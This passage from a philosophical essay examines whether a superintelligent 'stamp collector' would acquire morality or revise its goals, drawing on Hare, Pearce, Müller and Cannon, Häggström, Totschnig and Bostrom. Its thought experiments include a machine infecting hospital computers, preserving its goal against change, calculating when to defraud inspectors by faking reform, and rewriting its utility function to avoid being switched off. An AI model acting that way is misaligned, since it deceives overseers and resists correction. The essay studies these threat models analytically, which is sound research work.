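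Much still depends on how the programmer writes the new function. Yudkowsky warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, because a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before acting should ask them before it operates on them. The two men are describing different programs. If the function rewards the machine for getting a "yes" by any means, rewiring the programmers' brains would score highly. Surgery can't improve the score if the function refers to what the programmers meant when they gave the instruction. But the programmers have to know which function they have written before the machine is intelligent enough to tell them.

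Bensinger lists further difficulties. The early program may not understand even the instruction "Start understanding what I mean". Meaning may be thousands of separate problems with no common solution. What people mean may also depend so heavily on what they value that the programmers have to solve the problem of values anyway. In some cases the owner may not have meant anything definite. He probably never considered whether newly printed stamps should count, and few collectors would want a billion of them.

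A machine that overcame all these problems would be only as good as its owner. If he meant that it should get him stamps even if people died, it would understand him correctly and infect the hospitals.

### What people call right and wrong

The device's model predicts what people will write about ethics, so it must have some grasp of how they use the word "wrong". It could sort every possible act into those its owner would condemn and those he would accept. The work of the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare offers a way to explain what it would still lack.

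Hare distinguished two sides to the meaning of moral words, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*. The descriptive side comes from agreed standards for applying them, just as collectors call a stamp good if it is clean and undamaged. Someone with no interest in stamps can learn that standard and pick out good ones. The prescriptive side is a kind of instruction. If you sincerely agree that you ought to repay a loan, you are telling yourself to repay it, and therefore you want to.

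Someone who has only the descriptive side uses "right" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call right. The encyclopedia's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence and tells the judge, in a remorseful tone, that he knows what he did was wrong. The stamp collector would use moral words in the same way. On Hare's view, it would not be making a moral judgement, so its indifference wouldn't be surprising.

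Hare didn't think facts alone could force anyone to go further. The Japanese army captured him in Singapore in 1942 and made him work on the railway from Siam to Burma. In an unpublished paper written after the war, he imagined being an interpreter who tries to persuade a Japanese camp commander not to send sick prisoners out to work on the railway. He would make the commander see exactly what each choice involved, but after that, he wrote, "I can only leave him to choose." Hare later argued that anyone who makes moral judgements must give equal weight to everybody's preferences. But he accepted that people could escape this by not making moral judgements, and Hay's device never makes any.

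The idea of inverted commas doesn't fit everyone who is unmoved by their moral judgements. *Moral Motivation* describes a woman who works for 20 years to help the sick and poor, then decides she has done enough and loses the motivation, but still believes that she ought to continue. She isn't depressed, and she seems to mean "ought" as she always did. Some internalists now say that a judgement can be moral if it is suitably connected to others that do motivate, such as her own earlier judgements or those of her community. If a connection to the community's judgements is enough, the stamp collector might have real moral beliefs, because it could have learned them from people who are moved by them. It would then fully understand right and wrong without caring about them.

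In 2003, the philosopher Adina Roskies pointed to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain. They appear normal on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral judgements match other people's, but they often fail to act on them. Their skin conductance also doesn't change in the usual way when they encounter emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies took as a sign that they lacked motivation. Her critics replied that the patients may use moral words only to report what other people call right or wrong, or that they are motivated after all. The evidence doesn't settle this dispute, but it suggests that people can still work out the right answer after losing much of their ability to act on it.

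The stamp collector would be no less powerful if it understood only the descriptive side of moral words. As Yudkowsky points out in his Arbital article, a machine that can predict everything people will say about right and wrong doesn't need a "truer" understanding to forecast the rest of the world.

A critic might doubt that such accurate prediction is possible, because perhaps nobody can apply a word like "cruel" to unfamiliar cases without sharing the concern behind it. John McDowell and Margaret Little defend a related view, that a virtuous person sees a situation in a distinctive way and that seeing it this way necessarily motivates her. But the device could predict a kind woman's verdict by simulating her. Its model would then include her way of seeing things, which would help it forecast her emails, but it would still choose which packets to send by counting the resulting stamps. A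 novelist does something similar when she works out what a bigoted character would say.

### What agony is like

Knowing what agony is like seems different from knowing how people use a word. The British philosopher David Pearce doubts that anyone could know what agony is like and remain indifferent. He argued this in LessWrong comments under the name davidpearce. He also wrote a chapter (Pearce 2012) for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection about superintelligence.

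His argument goes roughly as follows. Suffering is part of the world, so a mind that doesn't know what it feels like is missing something real. Agony by its nature disturbs the person having it, so a mind that represented a patient's agony as neutral would misrepresent it. A mind that represented everybody's experiences accurately would see no reason to treat its own as special, so it would respond to the patient's agony as if it were its own.

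Pearce thinks natural selection has given each of us the illusion of being at the centre of the world. In his example, Jane wants to keep drinking with her friends, though she knows that tomorrow she will have a stronger wish not to have a hangover. She also wants a burger, though a cow has a much stronger wish not to have its throat cut. Jane acts on her present wishes because they are more vivid to her. Pearce thinks an ideally rational agent would satisfy the stronger wish in both cases.

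Hare similarly thought that to fully represent another person's situation, people must feel her preference as intensely as she does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He also distinguished pain from suffering. People can be indifferent to pain if it is slight or if they have had a prefrontal lobotomy, but suffering includes a desire to escape it.

For Hare, though, the preference that comes with this understanding is about an imagined case. A man who fully imagines being a patient will want the hospital's computers to keep running in the case where he is the patient. To form a preference about the actual patient, he has to ask what ought to happen whoever is in the bed, which is already a moral question.

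### Mary and perfect knowledge

The stamp collector may not know what agony is like. Its world model is perfect by stipulation, but a perfect model of the physical world might leave out experience.

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson raised this possibility in 1982 with the story of Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns about the world from a black-and-white television and comes to know every physical fact about colour and how people see it. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what seeing red is like, and concluded that the physical facts can't be all the facts, though he later changed his mind.

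The stamp collector may be in Mary's position with respect to pain. It knows which of the patient's nerves will fire, when she will scream and whom she will call. If Jackson's original conclusion was correct, it could know all this and still not know what she feels. Pearce says much the same about knowing what it is like to be a bat: "we can know all the third-person facts and be none the wiser."

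Other philosophers think that Mary learns no new facts. David Lewis thought she gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red. On his view, the device could know every fact about agony and lack only the ability to imagine it. Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything, because someone who knew all the physical facts could work out in advance how red would look to her. If he is right, the device could calculate what agony is like.

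These philosophers disagree about what perfect knowledge includes, but they can all accept that Mary predicts other people's behaviour as well before she leaves the room as she does afterwards. Hay can therefore stipulate a perfect predictor without deciding whether it knows what anything feels like. Pearce's argument applies to the predictor only if it has that knowledge.

Perhaps the device already has this knowledge, because its model simulates the patients. A sufficiently detailed simulation of someone in agony might be in agony too. That would be a good reason not to build the device, but it wouldn't make the device sympathetic, because the device could contain pain without feeling it, as a hospital does. For the argument to work, the part of the device that makes choices would have to feel the pain.

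### Can someone feel another's pain and not help?

Human cruelty suggests that even a stamp collector that felt what the patients feel might not care about them. A torturer, for example, chooses his methods because he knows how much they hurt. Pearce accepts that psychopaths know their victims suffer, and that they can often predict people's behaviour better than those people can themselves. But he thinks they represent the suffering inaccurately, because anyone who enjoys another person's panic has represented it as partly enjoyable, which it isn't for the person who feels it.

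Pearce compares this to electrical stimulation of a part of the brain that makes everything seem funny. He says a father being stimulated this way might find it funny that his child was drowning, and that the father would be wrong about what was happening to the child. Pearce contrasts psychopaths with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see another person touched. He says these people couldn't run slaughterhouses or death camps.

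"Accurate representation" risks coming to mean whatever makes people kind, which would make the claim true by definition. Pearce partly avoids this, because scientists can test for synaesthesia without asking whether the person is kind. But ordinary indifference is harder for him to explain than cruelty. A woman who has had kidney stones knows what they feel like and may still ignore a stranger who has them, and she gets no pleasure that could distort her view of his pain. Pearce could say that her memory is only a faint copy of it.

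Even a nurse who felt a perfect copy of her patients' pain might not help them. People in pain want to stop feeling it, and she could get relief either by treating her patients or by leaving the ward. A stamp collector that felt the patients' agony could likewise switch off the part of itself that feels it. To prefer helping them, it would have to care that *they* were in pain. Pearce answers that it is a mistake to treat one's own experiences as more important than other people's. Hay's device doesn't make this mistake, because it doesn't treat its own experiences as important either.

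An optimiser may also have no use for this kind of knowledge. When a LessWrong reader objected that a paperclip maximiser might have no motive to learn about pain, Pearce granted the point. He compared such a machine to a heroin addict who wants to learn only about his next supply, and said it would be too ignorant of the natural world to count as superintelligent. He may define the word that way, but a machine with this gap in its knowledge could still predict how the hospitals would respond to an infection and how many stamps it would print.

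Pearce also considered a machine that felt both the badness of agony and some alien kind of value in paperclips, and said he didn't know how it would choose. This problem doesn't arise for Hay's device, because its score doesn't depend on feelings. If Pearce is right that agony has to disturb whoever feels it, a machine that nothing can disturb can't feel agony, and a machine that could feel it would need a different design from Hay's.

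That design wouldn't necessarily be safe. Pearce doubts that a superintelligence that fully understood everyone's experiences would turn people into paperclips or deliberately make them suffer. But he can't rule out that it would turn them into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

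## Does intelligence include the ability to revise one's goals?

People sometimes decide that a goal they have pursued for years wasn't worth the effort. If people can judge their own goals and drop the bad ones, a much more intelligent machine should be able to do so too, and it might give up collecting stamps. Hay's device never reviews its goal, so on this view it lacks part of intelligence.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

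The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) used this idea in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* to criticise the usual argument that AI threatens human existence. They reconstruct that argument from two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that people may well build a superintelligent AI and would be unable to control it.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who warn about losing control of AI have in mind *general intelligence*, a mind like ours but better at nearly everything. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, skill at achieving the goals an agent already has. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

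Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't repair the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then apply to only one part of the machine's mind, and another part might still change its goals. The argument's defenders have to use the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn.

### If both premises are about general intelligence

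Bostrom's superintelligence outperforms people in virtually every domain, and ethics is presumably one of them. Müller and Cannon say that even a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence wouldn't do the same must hold that it can't reflect on its goals, that it can but doesn't, that it reflects but never revises them, or that it revises them but carries on as before. Müller and Cannon find all four implausible, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones.

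This fact about people proves that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but not that every general intelligence will. People also forget things, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence must be forgetful. Müller and Cannon also read the orthogonality thesis as denying any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. But Bostrom's claim is only about which goals an agent can have, so an agent could be able to reflect on its goal and still keep it.

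Cannon presented the paper on LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* and asked for criticism. One reader pointed out that human goals vary enormously and can last for years. Hitler wanted to kill whole peoples, Andrew Wiles wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and a Buddhist may want to reach nirvana. All of them had general intelligence, but it didn't lead them to the same goal.

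### If both premises are about instrumental intelligence

AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it isn't dangerous. It has no information about the world beyond the board, and getting better at Go wouldn't give it information about its power supply. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* similarly argues that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, can't become a general agent.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that seeks computing power, electricity and its own survival so that it can play better chess. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer has stepped outside the "frame" of the chessboard, which requires general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can step back from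 its task as the general does would stop before questioning its own goal.

Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a superintelligence that wants to win at Go. In the usual stories, it can work out that it won't win if somebody switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never seems to conclude that promises are worth keeping or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that it could reach the first set of conclusions but not the second.

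A simple line can be drawn, though, with only facts about how to win on the machine's side. The general's decision is instrumental too, since she gives up the battle to win the war. She could be a brilliant commander without ever asking whether her side ought to win. Hay's device does something similar when it abandons auctions for printers. Its world model already covers everything, so it has no narrow view to broaden, and a broader view wouldn't change how it scores outcomes.

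Müller and Cannon are right that nobody could turn AlphaGo into a threat just by making it better at Go. But they also have to show that a machine couldn't plan across the whole world unless it could question its final goal, and Hay seems to describe a machine that can plan this way without being able to question its goal.

In the LessWrong discussion, the paper's authors restated the argument they were criticising as the claim that there is a risk to humanity if a single AI system could both escape human control and have any goal. This version doesn't use the word "intelligence", so an ambiguity in that word can't refute it. It still leaves the factual question of whether a machine powerful enough to escape would also tend to revise its goals.

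Researchers still use "intelligence" in both ways. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists "intrinsic goal formation", the ability of an agent to generate its own goals, as a requirement. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) says that intelligence means optimising within a given goal, and that questioning the goal is a matter of wisdom. The stamp collector isn't generally intelligent by the broader definition, but it would still bring down the hospitals.

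### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that all intelligence is instrumental. He can't think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal.

He then considers the four options. A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, because it can think about anything people can. It couldn't revise a goal and then ignore the revision, because he defines an AI's "goal" as whatever it acts to achieve. He doesn't know how often it would reflect on its final goal, and suspects this may depend on its design. His defence therefore rests mainly on the remaining option, that it would almost never revise its final goal.

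Suppose something leads a paperclip maximiser to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a criterion for "better", and its only criterion is the number of paperclips. By that criterion, changing goals is nearly always a mistake. Häggström allows for unusual cases, such as a more powerful AI offering the maximiser a huge number of paperclips to change its goal.

Häggström's reply about AlphaGo+++ is less convincing. He distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Higher intelligence should make an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He says it is likewise false for AlphaGo+++ that killing all humans has negative utility, since its utility is the number of Go games it wins. But people who call the killing bad aren't talking about Go wins. His answer is better when he takes the claim to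 be about pleasure and suffering. The machine can then accept that killing everyone would greatly reduce the world's pleasure without caring about that.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

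This answer could explain away any change of goal, and Häggström later admits that it is somewhat circular. It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending. That assumption fails if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and be compelled to follow, though he doubts that there are. But one can check his answer against Hay's device without waiting to see what it does, because the design is public and contains no test of worthiness.

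Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument for existential risk. One is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on one's goals cannot reveal a better one. They think someone who claims this could no longer discuss with an opponent whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls that a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism himself and still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

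Alternatively, a superintelligence might see what is right but have no motive to do it. Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be dangerous. But a machine can lack *moral* motivation and still be highly motivated to do something else, as the stamp collector is to get stamps.

### Why would anyone give up collecting stamps?

A woman who has collected stamps since childhood might stop because she mostly enjoyed the company at her stamp club, and the club has closed. Collecting stamps was then an instrumental goal, and she dropped it because it no longer gave her that company. One LessWrong reader thinks most changes in human goals are like this. In his example, we want some chocolate, read how much fat it contains, and change our minds because we care more about being thin.

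Perhaps instead she loves stamps for their own sake, but has spent so many weekends at stamp fairs that her daughter has stopped inviting her to visit. She sells the collection because her daughter matters more to her. She may still feel a pang when she sees a rare stamp. Her final goals haven't changed, but she has noticed that two of them conflict and chosen between them.

Or she may come to think that collecting was never worth her time, and even the pang goes away. This looks much more like revising a final goal, but she is judging that goal by other things she cares about. If a friend asks her what changed, she might say that she had been showing off and has never liked people who show off, or that she wishes she had made something instead of just owning things.

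Another reader described ethical reasoning as weighing some desires against others. If someone tells you it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, you will ask why. If they say that too many bananas are yellow, you will ask why that matters. They can persuade you only if their answers eventually reach something you already find desirable or undesirable.

The woman's reasons to stop collecting depend on her other concerns. If she didn't care about her daughter, the lost weekends would be no reason to stop, nor would her vanity be one if she didn't mind showing off. If she cared only about stamps, she could still ask whether to go on collecting, but she could judge the answer only by how many stamps she would have.

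A demand for consistency won't change the stamp collector's goal, because ranking every outcome by how many stamps it yields is consistent. More information will only improve her methods. Boredom might stop her, but it is a feature of human minds that a designer would have to add to a machine.

People can also come to care about something new without reasoning their way to it. A man who has never liked children may hold his newborn son and find that he would do anything for him. This happens because he was already capable of responding to a baby that way. A machine's goals could change in the same way if its design let experience alter them, but greater skill at planning wouldn't produce such a change.

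The same LessWrong reader tried to show what caring about only one thing would be like. In their example, you are certain that the people around you are simulated characters without consciousness. Everyone real is in prison, including your children, and their captors will torture them forever unless White wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe the player with the black stones without worrying about honour, and reflecting on your goal would only make you more determined.

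The example shows that a thoughtful person can dismiss most of the considerations Müller and Cannon list. But the woman in it wants White to win for the sake of her children, so Go isn't her final goal. She would stop playing if she learned that the threat was a hoax, whereas AlphaGo+++ would continue because it has no goal beyond winning at Go.

People have many goals and often aren't sure which matter most. Häggström suggests that our flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion about what we want. But the woman who gives up stamps for her daughter seems to understand herself better than she did before.

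### Does being clever make people good?

Intelligence and morality may still be connected in a way that doesn't depend on the machine judging its own goal. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. Perhaps the intelligence that helped them understand physics also helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. The evidence isn't very strong, since some of them, including Einstein, were Jewish and had other reasons to oppose Hitler.

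The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more detailed version, which Dung also discusses. Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, engineers might struggle to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its mind. Most possible superintelligences might then be moral, but Railton doesn't say that all of them would be, so his view is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

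Dung replies that both arguments confuse moral *ability* with moral *goals*. A superintelligence could be the world's best writer of ethics papers and still care only about paperclips. It could also reconsider its goal, but would have no motive to change it. Dung compares it to someone who wants his football team to win. A person who stopped wanting this might join the other side, making his old team less likely to win.

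This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral knowledge alone would change the machine's goal, but it is less effective against Railton, whose claim is about how minds develop. If a machine acquired moral concern while learning to understand the world, it would have that concern before it could protect some other goal. Dung himself leaves open whether people can train a machine to have very broad abilities while rewarding it for any goal they like.

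Dung also has to explain why people change their final goals if superintelligences wouldn't. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But hunger strikers refuse food for a political cause, sometimes until they die, and it is hard to believe that they care about the cause only as a means to satisfying some more basic drive. He also suggests that machines may differ from us because a process separate from their reasoning may fix their goals. This is more plausible, and it is true of Hay's device by design.

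### An agent that gives itself the law

In robotics, an "autonomous" machine is one that can do its job without human guidance. Philosophers usually mean more by the word. For Kant, autonomous agents decide for themselves what principles to act on. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world could be autonomous in Kant's sense and might well change its final goal.

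The philosopher Totschnig objects to the idea of a fixed goal because he thinks an agent's goal isn't separate from its beliefs. As the agent learns more, it may change its mind both about what its goal means and about whether the goal is valid. He finds two familiar objections inconclusive. People change their life's direction, but perhaps only because evolution left them with a mess of competing drives. Willingness to reconsider one's goals seems to be a sign of intelligence, but perhaps only of *human* intelligence.

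He takes an example about meaning from the philosopher Steve Petersen. A superintelligence that wants paperclips might use up all the paper in the world, and everyone who could clip it, to make them. But it might instead decide that the resulting objects wouldn't be paperclips if nothing could ever use them to clip paper, and leave most of the universe alone.

The collector could revise its understanding of its goal without becoming any kinder. Stamps are for paying postage, so it might decide that a stamp has to be usable, which would require preserving a postal service. It might then keep a few people alive in a small town to write to one another, and print a trillion stamps that they could in principle use.

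A programmer could try to avoid the problem by describing stamps in exact physical terms, such as their size and chemical composition. Totschnig answers that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which may turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. A machine whose goal mentioned phlogiston would have to decide what to do when it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist.

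This is a real difficulty for a machine that has to interpret a written instruction, but not for Hay's device, whose utility function leaves it nothing to interpret. Anyone building an actual stamp collector would need such a function, though, and Totschnig gives good reasons to doubt that they could write one that keeps the same meaning whatever the machine learns.

His argument about validity is more ambitious. He says a general intelligence would understand what goals are and know that a goal has force only if some higher value supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. He thinks this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

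If every goal needs a higher value to justify it, that value seems to need justification too. The chain either goes on forever or stops at something the agent pursues without further justification, which is what defenders of orthogonality call a final goal. The stamp collector could know how people justify their goals without seeking a justification for its own.

The computer scientist Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, shows how a machine could change its goals while its highest value stays the same. Suppose it wants to serve humanity and makes paperclips because people need them. When it judges that there are enough, the value of serving humanity overrules the goal of making paperclips, and it starts making something else. Dennis isn't sure that such a machine would lack full autonomy, since it could be very flexible and most people would probably call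 it autonomous.

A designer can also leave an agent's highest goal partly unspecified. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* distinguishes a complete goal, such as maximising paperclips, from a goal that refers to something the agent still has to discover. If the owner in Hay's thought experiment had told his device to collect whatever is most worth collecting, it might start with stamps and later switch to rare books. It would have a reason to study what makes things worth collecting, and a standard for judging its earlier choices. But the owner would have supplied that standard, and somebody would still have to define what counts as finding the right answer.

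Totschnig concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser, but also that we can't hope for a superintelligence that stays under our control. Even if his argument succeeds, the first conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine that chose its own goals might choose one just as dangerous as maximising paperclips. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* likewise warns that systems able to develop their own goals may move away from human norms.

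### Paths through the space of goals

Häggström, building on a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, illustrates the disagreement by treating every possible goal as a point in a space. An agent that revises its goal moves from point to point, and it may eventually reach one where it stops. If the orthogonality thesis is true, most points could be stopping points. If moral truths compel every sufficiently intelligent agent, the only stopping point is the goal that morality prescribes. There could also be a few stopping points, or none, in which case the agent would never stop revising its goal.

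To illustrate the difference with a small invented model, suppose an agent gives people's welfare a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and stamps a weight of 1 − *w*. Hay's device has *w* = 0. Each time an agent reflects, it replaces *w* with a new value.

| Resting places | New value of *w* | Starting from 0 | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every point | *w* | Stays at 0 | Stays at 0.4 | Stays at 0.6 |
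| Only 1 | (1 + *w*) / 2 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, and on towards 1 | 0.7, 0.85, 0.925, and on towards 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, and on towards 1 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 3*w*² − 2*w*³ | Stays at 0 | 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, and on towards 0 | 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, and on towards 1 |

Under the rule with a single resting place, the stamp collector gains some concern for people the first time it reflects, though it had none before. Anyone who believes in this rule has to explain where that concern came from. The rule in the bottom row can only strengthen or weaken an existing concern, much as the woman gave up stamps because she already loved her daughter. It would make some agents with mixed motives more moral and others less, but it would not change the goal of Hay's device. A different rule with a few resting places might not include pure stamp collecting among them, so the device might not keep its goal under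 that rule.

A LessWrong reader gave a more realistic example in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. An American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might both become much more intelligent without changing sides, because each loves a particular country for historical rather than logical reasons. Other positions may be less stable. Someone who claims to care equally about all creatures but eats meat might, on reflection, have to change either that view or their diet. Another reader added that an agent may stop revising its goals because it has malfunctioned or become inflexible, so a stable goal hasn't necessarily survived careful thought.

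If a machine's reflection on its goals could end at any of a few final goals, Häggström says, AI developers should find out which of these are good and start each machine at a point from which reflection leads to a good one. Developers would have less freedom to choose a machine's goal than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but the starting point would still matter a great deal.

Even if revising goals always led to the same morality, the result might not be good for us. Müller and Cannon accept that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström points out that Bostrom considered a similar possibility: if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might want to turn everything, including us, into utilitronium. Bostrom suggested letting it have almost the whole accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for people and animals.

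How long an agent takes to revise its goals also matters, because Hay's device runs for only one year. One LessWrong reader imagined a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxy with computers and proves every possible theorem about Go. Only after 30 million years does it stop to reflect and realise that Go doesn't matter.

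## Would it change its own goal?

The stamp collector's program runs on a computer connected to the internet, so some sequences of packets would rewrite it. The device could break into its own computer, or pay a programmer to make the change. Either could change its goal without any judgement about whether stamps are worth collecting. But the device chooses its actions by counting the stamps each would produce, so it would send those packets only if no other action would produce more.

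### Why the present goal usually wins

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent the goal from changing. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. It doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will drop whenever it finds better means. Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in one sense more basic than self-preservation, because a program that can copy itself needn't protect any particular copy as long as some copy goes on pursuing the goal.

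Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die, and he knows that he would kill if he took it. Promising him that he would feel no regret afterwards wouldn't change his mind, since he isn't trying to avoid regret.

Hay's device plans the whole year at once, so changing its goal after that would not affect what it does. Suppose a different version can choose again after sending its first packet, and that this packet can replace its utility function with one that counts the people in good health at the end of the year. The figures are the same as in the earlier example.

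| First packet | What the device does next | Expected stamps | Expected change in the number of people in good health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | Infects the world's computers | 10,000,000 | −100 |
| Adopt human welfare | Warns the hospitals | 0 | +2,000 |

The device compares the numbers of stamps because its utility function counts stamps when it makes the choice. Keeping its goal leads to 10,000,000 stamps and changing it leads to 0, so it keeps its goal. It would change if it compared the numbers of healthy people, but then it would already care about people. A device that did care about people would refuse to become a stamp collector, because it would score keeping its goal at 2,000 and changing it at −100. Gandhi would keep his goal for the same reason as the stamp collector, and a better world model would only make each of them surer of what the change would lead to.

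*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and doesn't take the means that the goal requires. Once the stamp collector has given up its goal of collecting stamps, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has.

That may be right about which agents we should call irrational, but it doesn't change what an optimiser does. The device still has its goal when it predicts the results of giving that goal up, and it predicts fewer stamps, so it keeps the goal. A LessWrong reader of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* suspected that the dispute was about words. Whatever we call a "goal", this reader feared machines that want something harmful the way Gandhi wants to avoid murder.

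### When a change of goal pays

Now suppose a foundation owns 30 million old stamps and offers to add them to the collection of any machine that proves it has made human welfare its final goal. The foundation will keep the stamps in a vault until the year is over, so a machine that has changed its goal can't sell them to pay for medicine.

Changing its goal would now get the device 30 million stamps, and keeping it would get an expected 10 million. The device therefore changes its goal to get more stamps. Afterwards it warns the hospitals because it wants the patients to live. It would change its goal as long as the chance that the foundation would pay was above one in three.

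It would do better still by cheating. A successful fraud would bring in the foundation's stamps and leave the device free to infect the world's computers, for an expected total of 40 million. Suppose the device has a probability *q* of fooling the inspectors and can infect the computers either way. Fraud then yields an expected 10,000,000 + 30,000,000*q* stamps. This is less than the 30,000,000 from reforming only if *q* is below two-thirds, so the device prefers to reform only if the inspectors catch more than one fraud in three.

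Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goal:

- **Social signalling.** Other agents can see its goals and infer how it will behave. An agent that nobody trusts might make honouring its commitments a final goal, and let others check that it has.
- **Other agents' preferences.** Others may care about its goals for their own sake, and it could change them to please those agents or to frustrate them.
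- **Preferences about its own goals.** It may have the final goal of becoming an agent that certain values, such as compassion, motivate.
- **Storage costs.** Goals take up memory. If the device's utility function included a long rule for counting stamps on Mars, and it was very unlikely to find any there, it might delete the rule to save space.

A couple who decide to have a child may expect to love it for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. Bostrom suggests that they may have a final goal of becoming people who care about someone in that way. Hay's device has no such goal, so nothing in its design motivates it to become compassionate.

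The other three situations can change the stamp collector's goal, but not particularly towards morality. If the foundation had wanted machines to hate hospital patients, the stamp collector would have come to hate them for the same 30 million stamps.

### A counterexample from bargaining

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use this kind of bargaining to object to the thesis. In their story, a paperclip maximiser reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. Later it splits the weight equally between paperclips, the programmers' wishes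 and the flourishing of humanity, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check it. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

Miller and his co-authors think most such changes require three conditions: the machine expects the change to serve its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function. A more intelligent machine would understand bargaining better and see more clearly which changes would serve its current goal. Its final goal would then depend on its intelligence, which the orthogonality thesis seems to deny.

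Their story is a counterexample only to the *strong* thesis, which they define as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in any environment. The *weak* thesis is only that each such combination is possible in some environment. They accept that the full thesis applies if a machine is by far the most powerful agent around, and so needn't care how others treat it.

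Bostrom's claim is about which agents are possible, so the weak thesis is enough to support it. Hay's device also seems to have no need to bargain, since it fills the world with stamps as soon as its owner switches it on. A less powerful stamp collector that needed people's help for years might well have reason to change its goal.

Some of the changes that Miller and colleagues describe would make a machine kinder, but many wouldn't. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has made itself hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. A machine might also make itself want to take revenge even when doing so harms it, or to carry out blackmail threats. In another example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of maximising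 paperclips.

They also consider many evenly matched machines competing for scarce resources. Any machine that kept much weight on its original goal would lose out to rivals that had used that weight to win allies. The survivors might end up with almost the same utility function, but they would have converged on whatever influences other powerful machines, and people might have little to offer in such a contest.

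A series of sensible changes can turn a goal into its opposite. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a stronger machine whose goal is to have more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. By their mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the original paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule, when it first changed its goal, against any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. But its partner would then have less reason to trust it, because the original goal would still have so much control.

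### What Everitt and his colleagues proved

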